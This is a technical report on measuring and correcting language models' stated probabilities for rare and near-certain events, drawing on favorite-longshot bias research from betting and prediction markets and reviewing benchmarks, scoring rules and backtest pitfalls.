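# Correcting language models' small and large probability statements: betting-odds methods and standard recalibration

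## Stated probabilities, calibration and the favorite-longshot bias

People can ask a language model how likely it is that a bill will pass or that a shipment will arrive late. Suppose the model gives an event a 5% probability, the event would cost the user $10,000, and a precaution would prevent it. At 5%, the precaution is worth up to $500. If events that the model puts at 5% actually happen 1% of the time, it is worth up to $100, and if they happen 10% of the time, up to $1,000. The user therefore needs to know which probability to act on, because near the ends of the scale an error of a few percentage points can change the amount worth spending several times over.

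Economists and psychologists have studied a similar problem in betting since the 1940s. At many racetracks and exchanges, the probabilities implied by the odds are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Betting researchers routinely correct for this, and their methods might also be useful for correcting language models' stated probabilities.

In this report, a model's stated probability is the number it writes when asked how likely an event is. It differs from the probabilities that the model computes for its own next words. For example, a model asked how likely a bill is to pass might compute a 40% chance that it writes "5" next and a 20% chance that it writes "10", but neither percentage is a forecast of whether the bill will pass.

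### Calibration, scores and log-odds

A user can check a model's 5% forecasts only as a group, because a single one is compatible with either outcome. Under the standard definition, given in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), a forecast is calibrated if, among the cases where it took the value *p*, the event happened in a fraction *p* of them. If a model gives each of 200 events a 5% probability and is calibrated, about 10 of them should happen. If only 3 happen, the frequency is 1.5% and the model's 5% is too high.

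A reliability diagram plots this comparison. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis shows how often the events happened, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The 200 questions above would give a point below the diagonal, at 5% on the horizontal axis and 1.5% on the vertical. The usual way to draw the curve is to sort forecasts into bins and count how often the events in each bin happened, so its shape depends partly on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data by fitting the best non-decreasing step function.

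The Brier score and the log score both measure forecast quality, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so the same forecast scores 0.051 if the event does not happen and 3.00 if it does. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

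The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts at or near 0% and 100%. If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score, and a single such case makes the average log score infinite over any number of forecasts. This happened to the Korean Space Weather Agency in a set of solar-flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 that Dimitriadis and colleagues examined. The agency's forecasts were well calibrated on the whole and beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score (0.184 against 0.193), but their mean log score was infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score because it treats calling a very improbable thing impossible as "an unforgivable sin". Someone who has to insure against rare disasters may think such a severe penalty is appropriate.

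These scores measure more than calibration. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but nearly useless. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore split a mean score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events from non-events), plus the problem's uncertainty. For the Dublin forecasts, the Brier score splits as 0.193 = 0.034 − 0.052 + 0.211. Relabeling the forecasts while keeping their order, for example by changing every 5% to 2%, can at best remove the 0.034. It cannot make the forecasts better at distinguishing flare days from quiet ones. The same limit applies to correcting a language model's probabilities after the fact.

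The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 95% has +2.94. The log-odds scale spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so going from 5% down to 1% is a move of 1.65, about as large as going from 50% down to 16%. Most statistical corrections of forecasts work on this scale, because shifting or stretching log-odds can never produce a probability below 0 or above 1.

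### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the total payout, stake included, on a winning bet of one unit. Their reciprocal is the quoted probability. If a football match has decimal odds of 1.25 on a home win, 5.00 on a draw and 12.50 on an away win, the quoted probabilities are 80%, 20% and 8%. They sum to 1.08, a total called the booksum, even though exactly one of the three results must happen. To receive $100 whatever the result, a bettor would have to stake $80, $20 and $8, or $108 in all. The extra $8 is the bookmaker's margin.

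The visitors' probability implied by the odds depends on how the bookmaker spread the margin across the outcomes. Whelan, in *Calculating the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, notes that if every outcome carries the same margin, dividing each quoted probability by the booksum recovers the bookmaker's own probabilities exactly (here 7.4% for the visitors). Whelan adds that betting markets typically do not meet that condition.

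Other kinds of betting also produce booksums above 1. In pari-mutuel betting at a racetrack, all stakes go into one pool, and the winners share what is left after the track takes its cut. A cut of 13% gives a booksum of 1/(1−0.13), or about 1.15. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 32 cents can be read as a probability of 32%. Six days before a US inflation release in May 2025, a trader on the exchange Kalshi could buy "Yes, above 0.3%" for 32 cents or "No" for 72 cents. These prices give a booksum of 1.04, and the excess over 1 is the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask.

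### The favorite-longshot bias

Griffith's 1949 paper, *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, compared odds with results in 1,386 races, most of them run in the spring and August of 1947. If horses at decimal odds of 5 have a one-in-five chance of winning, 100 of them should produce 20 winners, so the number of winners multiplied by the odds should equal the number of horses entered. After allowing for the track's cut and the rounding of payouts, Griffith found that this product was larger than the number of entries at short odds and smaller at long odds. Favorites therefore won more often than the betting implied, and longshots less often. The product equaled the number of entries at odds of 6.1, a probability of 0.16. For races in August 1934, when bettors had far less money to spend, the corresponding probability was 0.18.

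This is the favorite-longshot bias, and later studies have found it in much larger samples than Griffith's. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used 5.6 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and backing the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. All three figures include the track's cut, so the evidence of bias is the difference between them. Snowberg and Wolfers found a similar pattern in Australia and Britain, where bookmakers set some or all of the odds. The few exceptions they list come from Hong Kong and Japan. Researchers still disagree over whether the bias arises because bettors like risk or because they misjudge small chances.

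The fullest evidence on cheap contracts in prediction markets comes from *Makers and Takers*, by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026). They collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025, at closing and at daily intervals up to ten days before. Counting both sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices, about two-thirds of them at 10 cents or less or at 90 cents or more. They then plotted the share of contracts that won against the price, which is a reliability diagram. The points followed the diagonal fairly well but were below it at low prices and above it at high ones. Their fitted straight line crosses the diagonal near 51 cents and implies that a Yes contract at 5 cents wins about 3.4% of the time and one at 95 cents about 96.5%.

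An error of a point and a half can cause a large percentage loss on a cheap contract, because the buyer has so little at stake. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time. Its buyer loses 40% on average, while the person on the other side, who paid 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, gains about 2%. This is how buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less could lose over 60% while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned only a little. Traders who accepted someone else's offer ("takers") had an average return of −31.46% per contract, and those who had posted the offer ("makers") had an average return of −9.64%. The bias was weaker in 2025 than in 2024, but still present.

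Calibration also depends on how far away a market's end is. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, nearly all open for a month or more. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The gap was wider for prices more than 100 days from the end than for later ones. Page and Clemen had predicted this, since traders who must lock up money for months have less reason to buy an expensive contract that is slightly underpriced. Their curve bends back to the diagonal at both extremes, so prices very close to 0 or 1 were about right. On Kalshi, by contrast, the cheapest contracts were the worst value, so the term "favorite-longshot bias" covers curves that differ in the last few percent.

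*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades on the exchange Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar when all the money was pooled, though that estimate is too noisy to rule out zero. They lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when related contracts were grouped by event and every event counted equally. Longshots in sports made money on both of the study's main measures. The bias is common, but its size and direction vary with the type of market and the weighting method, so a user can't apply one published figure everywhere.

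### Hedging and overconfidence on the same diagram

A hedging forecaster states probabilities too close to 50%. On a reliability diagram, the forecaster's curve starts below the diagonal on the left, because events given a 5% probability happen less than 5% of the time. It crosses the diagonal in the middle and is above it on the right. A betting market with the favorite-longshot bias produces a curve of the same shape, with price in place of stated probability. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 0 and 1, so the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

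A single slope can describe the bend. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fits a line in which the log-odds of the event equal an intercept plus a slope times the log-odds of the price. When the intercept is near 0, a slope above 1 means hedging and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. The table shows how two illustrative slopes would change five forecasts.

| Stated probability | Frequency if the forecaster hedges (slope 1.5) | Frequency if the forecaster is overconfident (slope 0.7) |
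|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 98.8% | 88.7% |

The two Intrade points from Page and Clemen correspond to slopes of about 1.2 and 1.4. Le's own data, 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, contain both shapes. On Kalshi the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closes to 1.32 more than a month ahead, which agrees with Page and Clemen about time. But the kind of event matters as much. Kalshi's political contracts priced at 75 cents came true about 89% of the time, and its weather contracts at the same price about 69%. A user who "corrected" the weather prices for favorite-longshot bias would make them worse. (Le leaves out prices below 5 and above 95 cents, so these slopes are poor evidence about the far tails. Bürgi and colleagues, who kept those prices and looked only at the last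 ten days, found politics one of the less biased categories.)

Hedging also differs from the betting bias in where the curve crosses the diagonal. For yes-or-no questions, the crossing would normally be expected near 50%, so a hedging model that gives an event a 30% chance has overrated it. Griffith's bettors chose among nine horses on average, and their curve crossed at 16%, so they underrated a favorite with a quoted chance of 30%.

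A model that hedges and a market that overprices longshots both overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. Betting researchers commonly correct market odds with the proportional, Shin or power method. All three set the size of the correction from the amount by which the booksum exceeds 1, which reflects the bookmaker's margin, and none needs a record of outcomes. A language model charges no margin, so it is unclear whether the similar bias is enough for these methods to work on its probabilities.

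## Measuring errors at small and large probabilities

Before correcting a model's stated probabilities, a user has to compare a record of its forecasts with the outcomes to find out how far off the probabilities are and in which direction. This involves choosing how to ask for the probabilities, grouping the answers by stated probability, collecting enough of them, scoring them in a way that is sensitive to errors near 0 and 1, and checking that the outcomes are correct. Mistakes at any of these steps tend to do the most harm near 0 and 1, where a few wrong cases can double or halve the observed frequency of the rare outcome.

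### Asking for the probability of "yes"

The prompt should ask for the probability that the event happens. Many prompts instead ask for an answer and the model's confidence in it. A model that gives a bill a 10% chance of passing would then answer "no" with 90% confidence. This is the same forecast, but if the 90% is recorded as the probability of "yes", it will be scored as if the model had given the bill a 90% chance of passing.

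This probably happened in KalshiBench, the benchmark from Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tested five models on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" and then for the confidence that the answer is "yes", but it added that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. One model, GPT-5.2-XHigh, gave a number below 50 only once. Yet Nel's accuracy figures imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the questions, so most of its numbers were presumably its confidence in "no". Nel scored them as probabilities of "yes" and attributed the mismatch to overconfidence. Counting the "no" answers with a number above 50 would reveal the problem.

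Other parts of the prompt also affect the measured error. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast events in simulated worlds and varied the number of questions per prompt for eight of the models. These eight overstated the probability of rare events by an average of 15.1 percentage points with one question per prompt and 7.2 with fifty. Copying may explain a little of this, because the prompt used 0.65 to illustrate the answer format and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 on 24.5% of the one-question prompts. A correction measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, so users should save the full prompt and model version with every forecast.

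Models also round. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their quiz answers. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 whole numbers available. If models round forecasts in the same way, a stated 5% may stand for anything from 3% to 7%, and a whole-number scale can't express probabilities between 0% and 1%. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual 0 to 100, but it would be a poor choice for small probabilities because each step is worth five percentage points. It is better to allow decimals and to list the exact values the model uses before sorting them into bins.

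Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment because their log-odds are infinite, and a wrong one gets an infinite log score. Some prompts discourage these values. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, uses a prompt that forbids them unless the outcome is truly impossible or certain. Extreme values can also be moved inward before scoring, as Lee and colleagues did with limits of 0.001 and 0.999. The limit then determines the penalty for a wrong forecast of 0 or 1. If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the log score is 6.9 with a lower limit of 0.001 and 4.6 with a lower limit of 0.01. Anyone who adjusts values this way should keep the original forecasts and report the limit.

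### Grouping by forecast or by true chance

A reliability diagram groups events by the probability that the forecaster stated. Grouping the same events by their true probability, if it is known, can give the opposite impression of the forecasts.

Suppose that 90 events each have a true chance of 1% and 10 others each have a true chance of 21%. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart gives all 100 a probability of 3%. On average, 0.9 events in the first group and 2.1 in the second happen, or 3 in 100, so the forecaster is calibrated, even though the forecast for the 90 rarer events is three times their true chance.

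| Group | Questions | Stated probability | Expected frequency | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 3% | 100 | 3% | 3% | None |
| True chance of 1% | 90 | 3% | 1% | Three times too high |
| True chance of 21% | 10 | 3% | 21% | Seven times too low |

Cutting the forecaster's 3% to 1% would worsen the average Brier score by 0.0004 and the average log score by 0.013, even though the 90 rare events alone might seem to justify the cut. The user sees the same "3%" on every question and would have to cut all of them, but three events in a hundred would still happen. To correct a forecast, a user needs to know how often events happen when the model's forecast is 3%, and only grouping by forecast gives that frequency. Grouping by true chance shows how much the forecaster could gain from better information, which changing the 3% to another number cannot supply.

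The opposite case also occurs. Suppose 100 events each have a true chance of 5%, and a model assigns 2% to a random half of them and 8% to the rest. The forecasts average 5%, so they look accurate when grouped by true chance. But when they are grouped by forecast, the events in both groups happen 5% of the time on average, so the user should change both forecasts to 5%.

Psychologists met this problem in studies of human judgment. People generally appeared underconfident, with judgments too close to the middle, when researchers grouped the data by objective probability, and overconfident when they grouped it by stated judgment. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and found both results in the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people start from a true judgment and random error shifts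 the number they report. Many of the most extreme reports are extreme because error pushed them outward, so the events' true chances are less extreme than the reports. When an event's true chance is itself extreme, error has more room to push the report toward the middle than away from it.

A later critique, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), examined whether such overconfidence is a real bias. The answer matters for psychology, but a user doesn't need it to correct forecasts. If events that a model puts at 2% happen 5% of the time, 5% is the number to act on, whether the cause is bias or noise.

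Language models can produce the same double pattern. In a strategy game, one of their simulations, Lee and colleagues replayed each position 1,000 times to estimate the true chance of every event. When events are grouped by true chance, the forecasts look severely hedged. Events whose true chance averaged 9% got an average forecast of 26%, and those whose true chance averaged 91% got 38%. When the same events are grouped by forecast, the forecasts look overconfident. Forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, but the true chance of those events averaged 43.6%. Forecasts of 90% or more averaged 92.2%, but the true chance averaged 69.9%.

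Lee and colleagues point out that even the second pair of figures is no guide to correcting the models elsewhere, because they selected the questions by the events' true probabilities. They spread these probabilities evenly between 5% and 95% in the main set and put rarer events in a separate set, so nearly every forecast below 5% in the main set was bound to be too low. A user's test questions should come from the same source as the questions the user will later ask, without being filtered by true probability.

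Filtering by outcome is even worse. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that scoring only the cases in which an extreme event happened, such as a flood or a market crash, rewards forecasters who overstate its probability.

### How many forecasts the tail needs

Suppose a model says 5% and the events really happen 2% of the time. To detect this, the user needs about 330 resolved forecasts near 5%. The figure assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that a calibrated model would fail the test at most about one time in twenty and a model with this error would fail it four times in five. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the actual frequency, the usual approximation is

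*n* = [(1.96 √(*p*(1−*p*)) + 0.84 √(*q*(1−*q*))) / (*p*−*q*)]²

| Stated probability | Actual frequency | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 38 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 |
| 5% | 2% | 330 |
| 5% | 3% | 810 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,600 |

The 50% and 28% row is included for comparison because going from 50% to 28% is the same change in log-odds as going from 5% to 2%. Detecting an error of that size takes nearly nine times as many forecasts near 5% as near 50%, because most forecasts in the tail resolve the expected way and provide little information. Among 330 forecasts of 5%, 16 or 17 events should occur if the model is calibrated, compared with 6 or 7 if the true frequency is 2%, so the conclusion depends on a difference of about ten events.

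Small bins are therefore nearly useless for measuring calibration at very small or large probabilities. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 forecasts of 5%, the observed frequency will be off by five percentage points or more 62% of the time. Published reliability diagrams often have end bins of about this size. For example, the best-calibrated model in KalshiBench made 36 forecasts below 10% and 20 above 90%.

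A user with little data can pool small and large probabilities by treating a 95% forecast for "yes" as a 5% forecast for "no". This is reasonable only if the errors at the two ends mirror each other. If a model overstates "yes" at both ends, the errors cancel in the pooled group and the model looks calibrated.

The numbers in the table also hold only if the questions are independent, and the outcomes of real questions often share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of them depended on who won the presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner would have been right on many questions at once. A common correction is to divide the number of forecasts by 1 + (*m*−1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in each related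 group and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 330 forecasts are equivalent to only about 118 independent ones, and the user would need 924 to get the intended power.

How researchers handle related questions can change their conclusions, as it did in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's analysis of cheap Polymarket contracts. Nel allowed at most two questions from any one series. To keep all the questions, a user can calculate uncertainty by resampling whole events instead of single forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single election or pandemic decides the result.

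Calibration can mislead when outcomes are mutually exclusive. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% will be perfectly calibrated whoever wins, because exactly one of the 100 events must happen. Perfect calibration across these 100 forecasts is therefore no evidence of skill.

### What average scores miss

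The average calibration error, usually called the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency across bins of forecasts, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. An error of three percentage points counts the same at 5% as at 50%, although it is more than half of a 5% forecast and only 6% of a 50% forecast. If a tenth of all forecasts are at 5% and should be at 2%, they add only 0.003 to the average.

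Wide bins can completely hide a tail error. With ten equal-width bins, every forecast below 10% falls into the same bin. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to 200 events and 9% to another 200, and 5% of the events in each group happen. The bin's average forecast and observed frequency are both 5%, so its calibration error is zero, even though a user who relied on the 1% forecasts would face five times the risk they expected.

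The conclave example shows another weakness of calibration error. Suppose a better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95 cardinals. The forecaster gave each front-runner 10%, but 20% of them were elected, so this forecaster has a worse calibration error than the one who gave every cardinal 1%. The proper scores rank the better-informed forecaster higher, with a Brier score of 0.0085 instead of 0.0099 and a log score of 0.032 instead of 0.056 (lower is better for both).

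The Brier score is also barely sensitive to errors in the tail. For an event with a true chance of 2%, the table gives the excess score of three forecasts, which is how much worse each would score on average than a forecast of 2%. The log scores use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 0.6% | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
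| 0% | 0.0004 | Infinite |

The excess Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, so it depends on the distance in percentage points. When the true chance is 2%, a forecast of 0.6% scores better than one of 5%. Even calling the event impossible scores better than 5%. The log score depends much more on ratios. The 5% forecast is 2.5 times too high and the 0.6% forecast is 3.3 times too low, and their log scores are about equally bad.

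The better score depends on the decisions the forecasts will guide. A user might buy a precaution whenever its price, as a share of the possible loss, is below the stated probability. The forecast then leads to a bad choice only if the price lies between the stated probability and the true one. If all prices from 0% to 100% of the loss are equally common, the average cost of these bad choices is proportional to the excess Brier score. The log score corresponds to the case where prices near 0% or 100% of the loss are much more common than those in between. It is probably the better score for someone insuring against rare disasters, where the premium is a small fraction of the loss.

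Averaging over a mixed set of questions makes the Brier score even less sensitive to the tail. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets about 0.10 and ranks higher. Lee and colleagues used the log score for their rare events because, when an event's true chance is 5% or less, any forecast between 0% and 5% has an excess Brier score of at most 0.0025.

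The choice of question can also hide errors. Forecasters often turn a quantity into a yes-or-no question, such as whether measles cases will exceed some number. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for ranges of possible values and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. On series that grow ever faster and may then collapse, more capable models did worse at long horizons, mainly because they set the upper end of the range far too high. When Merrill and colleagues computed Brier scores for the same forecasts at a single threshold, the more capable models appeared to do better. A user interested in unlikely extremes should therefore ask about several thresholds, including distant ones.

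Weather forecasters have a similar difficulty. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple to very flexible, and none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Training the models to do better on extremes improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. Extreme wind speeds need not have extreme probabilities, but the lesson about averages still applies.

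It is best to report results for small and large probabilities separately. For each narrow range of stated probabilities, such as 0–2%, 2–5% and 5–10% and their counterparts above 90%, the user can list the number of forecasts, the number of events expected from them, the number that happened (with a confidence interval) and the log score.

### Market prices as a yardstick

Comparing a model with current market prices is faster than collecting hundreds of resolved forecasts. Paleka and colleagues report that the benchmark ForecastBench used human crowd forecasts as its standard for unresolved questions. They warn that a model with access to a search engine could reach that standard by finding the crowd's forecast and copying it.

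Prices are also biased in the tail. Bürgi and colleagues estimate that a 5-cent contract on Kalshi wins about 3.4% of the time. A correct forecast of 3.4% would appear 1.6 percentage points too low when compared with the price, while a model that copied the price would appear perfect. Correcting a model until it agrees with the market would build this favorite-longshot bias into its forecasts.

The gap between buying and selling prices adds to the uncertainty. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, the gap was four cents. On a contract offered at 5 cents, the same gap would leave a range of implied probabilities from 1% to 5%.

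Prices are still useful when few questions have resolved. With 50 resolved questions and a true frequency of 3.4%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is more than the bias in the price. With 330 questions, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, and it keeps falling with more data, while the bias in the price remains. So prices can help to spot gross errors early on, but the size of a correction should come from outcomes. Paleka and colleagues also suggest giving the model the market price and measuring how much the model improves on it.

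### Leaked and wrong outcomes

The other shortcut is a backtest, in which the model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. It gives results immediately, but they are valid only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways outcomes can leak.

Search engines can leak later information even when a user asks only for pages from before a certain date. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and the ranking of results reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the pandemic. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study that also found leaks in searches filtered by date.

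Leaks of this kind can make a calibrated model look as if it hedges. Suppose 300 events each have a 5% chance, so about 15 happen, and the model would normally forecast 5% for each. During the backtest, it finds traces of 10 of the 15 and assigns those 99%. Of the 290 events still at 5%, only 5 happen, or 1.7%. The user would conclude that the model's 5% should be 1.7%, and would then understate the risk by two-thirds on real questions, where nothing leaks.

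The choice of questions can cause the opposite error. A backtest needs questions with known answers, and some questions can resolve early only if the answer is yes. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can't resolve to no in 2024. If a data set includes such questions when they resolve and omits them when they stay open, it overrepresents events that happened, and calibrated 5% forecasts look too low. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

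Questions written from news reports after the events have a similar bias, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what did not. They can also contain clues to the answers. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the questions in one such set correctly.

Finally, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues call these dates "more of a guideline than a guarantee". GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, yet when told that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in the middle of that month. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed such a meeting in October. Testing only on events after the model's release is safer, and the safest method is to record forecasts now and wait for the events.

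Even then, some outcomes will be recorded incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an automated search system resolved. Such errors hardly matter for mid-range probabilities, but for very small ones, false events can outnumber real ones. If 2% of all outcomes are recorded incorrectly, events with a true chance of 1% appear to happen about 3% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated model seems to understate them by a factor of three. Nearly all of this distortion comes from events wrongly recorded as having happened. Among 1,000 such questions, there would be about 30 recorded events, 20 of them false, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

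## Which way model forecasts err

Published studies disagree about whether language models are too cautious or overconfident near 0% and 100%. The developers of one forecasting system found models too cautious, while a test on market questions found them overconfident at both ends of the scale. In a set of simulated cities, all 24 models tested overestimated the probability of rare events. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped the forecasts, what the models could read and what the prompts asked for.

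### Rare and near-certain events in simulated worlds

Because real questions supply few rare events, Lee and colleagues tested models on Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They ran 15 cities without a player, paused each one twice, and wrote a report on its state, history and past disasters. As with the strategy game described earlier, they estimated each event's true chance from 1,000 replays.

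The 24 models saw only the report and the questions. For 940 of the 3,000 questions, the true chance was above zero but no more than 5%, and it averaged 1.5%. Every model's mean forecast for these questions was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, or about 3 to 20 times the true average.

The table gives some of the excess log scores on these rare events, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). For comparison, a forecast of 10% for an event with a 1.5% chance has an excess score of 0.087 bits.

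| Forecaster | Excess log score on rare events (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5% for every event | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.066 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.075 |
| Claude Fable | 0.084 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.101 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.105 |
| Base rate from the other cities | 0.124 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.599 |

No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, but that constant had an unfair advantage because whoever chose it knew that no event in the set had a higher chance. More capable models overshot less. The rank correlation between a model's mean forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.68. Exceptions included GPT-4.1, which scored slightly better than the much more capable Claude Sonnet 5.

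Lee and colleagues grouped these events by true chance, which tends to make even calibrated forecasts of rare events look too high. The base rate in the table gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. For each question, it is the average chance of the same event in the other cities, so it has no built-in tendency to overestimate, yet it scores 0.124 on the rare events. Sixteen of the 24 models did better. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model's 5% forecasts are too high in Micropolis. Testing that would require all the 5% forecasts, including those for likelier events and for the 826 questions whose event never happened in any replay.

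The result does matter to someone who already knows the events are rare. Suppose an engineer has a list of possible failures and good evidence that none has more than a 5% chance of happening. If the models behave as they did in Micropolis, the engineer would do better to write 5% next to every item than to ask any of the models.

The engineer might see even larger errors by asking about one failure at a time. The main Micropolis run put 50 questions in each prompt. In the eight-model experiment described earlier, the average overstatement was about twice as large with one question per prompt as with 50. Putting more questions in each prompt lowered the forecasts but did not make the models noticeably better at telling more likely events from less likely ones, since the correlation between forecasts and true chances stayed between 0.60 and 0.65 throughout.

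Lower probabilities help with rare events and hurt elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also tested models on the strategy game FreeCiv, first with one question per prompt and later with questions in groups. In the grouped run, the average excess log score on rare events improved from 0.56 to 0.33 bits, but the excess Brier score on near-certain events worsened from 0.29 to 0.41. The two runs also differed in date and, for two models, in the server, so the grouping may not be the only cause. In the grouped run, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of all 24 models on rare events and the third-worst on mid-range ones. GPT-5 Nano came second on rare events and second from last on mid-range ones. Both models gave low probabilities to nearly everything, so they would look like the best forecasters in a test of rare events alone.

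Fifty FreeCiv questions were about near-certain events, with true chances of at least 95%, and every model did worse on them than a constant forecast of 50%. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a typical error of about 51 percentage points. Choosing the questions by their true chance can't fully explain this, because that also affects the base rate from the other games, which still beat every model. A more likely explanation is that the models expected too little change. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after the point where Lee and colleagues paused it. On the mid-range questions, forecasts averaged 21 to 26 percentage points too low for events and thresholds, but had no overall bias for questions about which of two civilizations would be ahead.

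Models do give extreme probabilities when the report nearly settles the question. A third simulator modeled an epidemic in two regions, and eight of its questions asked which region would have more cases later. The region that led on day 20 almost always stayed ahead. Fourteen of the 24 models came within 0.05 bits of the true chances, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 97% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's score corresponds to about 99.9%.

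### Caution and overconfidence on real questions

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a tendency toward more cautious forecasts. In the paper's system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several agents each search the news and make a forecast. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements, runs further searches and chooses one probability, which the system corrects with a formula.

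Models reportedly pull their forecasts toward 50%, for example by giving 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Even when the outcome is certain, they often answer 95%, with reasoning such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". The same bias would lead them to give 5% to events that can't happen.

The 85% can only be an illustration, since nobody can observe the true probability of a one-off event. Pushing the forecasts away from 50% improved their scores on resolved questions, which is stronger evidence that they were too close to 50%.

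Combining forecasts can also produce hedging, even if none of the individual forecasts is hedged. Suppose two agents start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 10%. Each piece divides the odds by nine, so together they justify about 1.2%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 10%. If both agents instead read the same article, 10% is correct. The supervisor in the AIA system reads the agents' reasoning and may avoid some of this error, but a user who averages several runs should expect it whenever the runs draw on different information.

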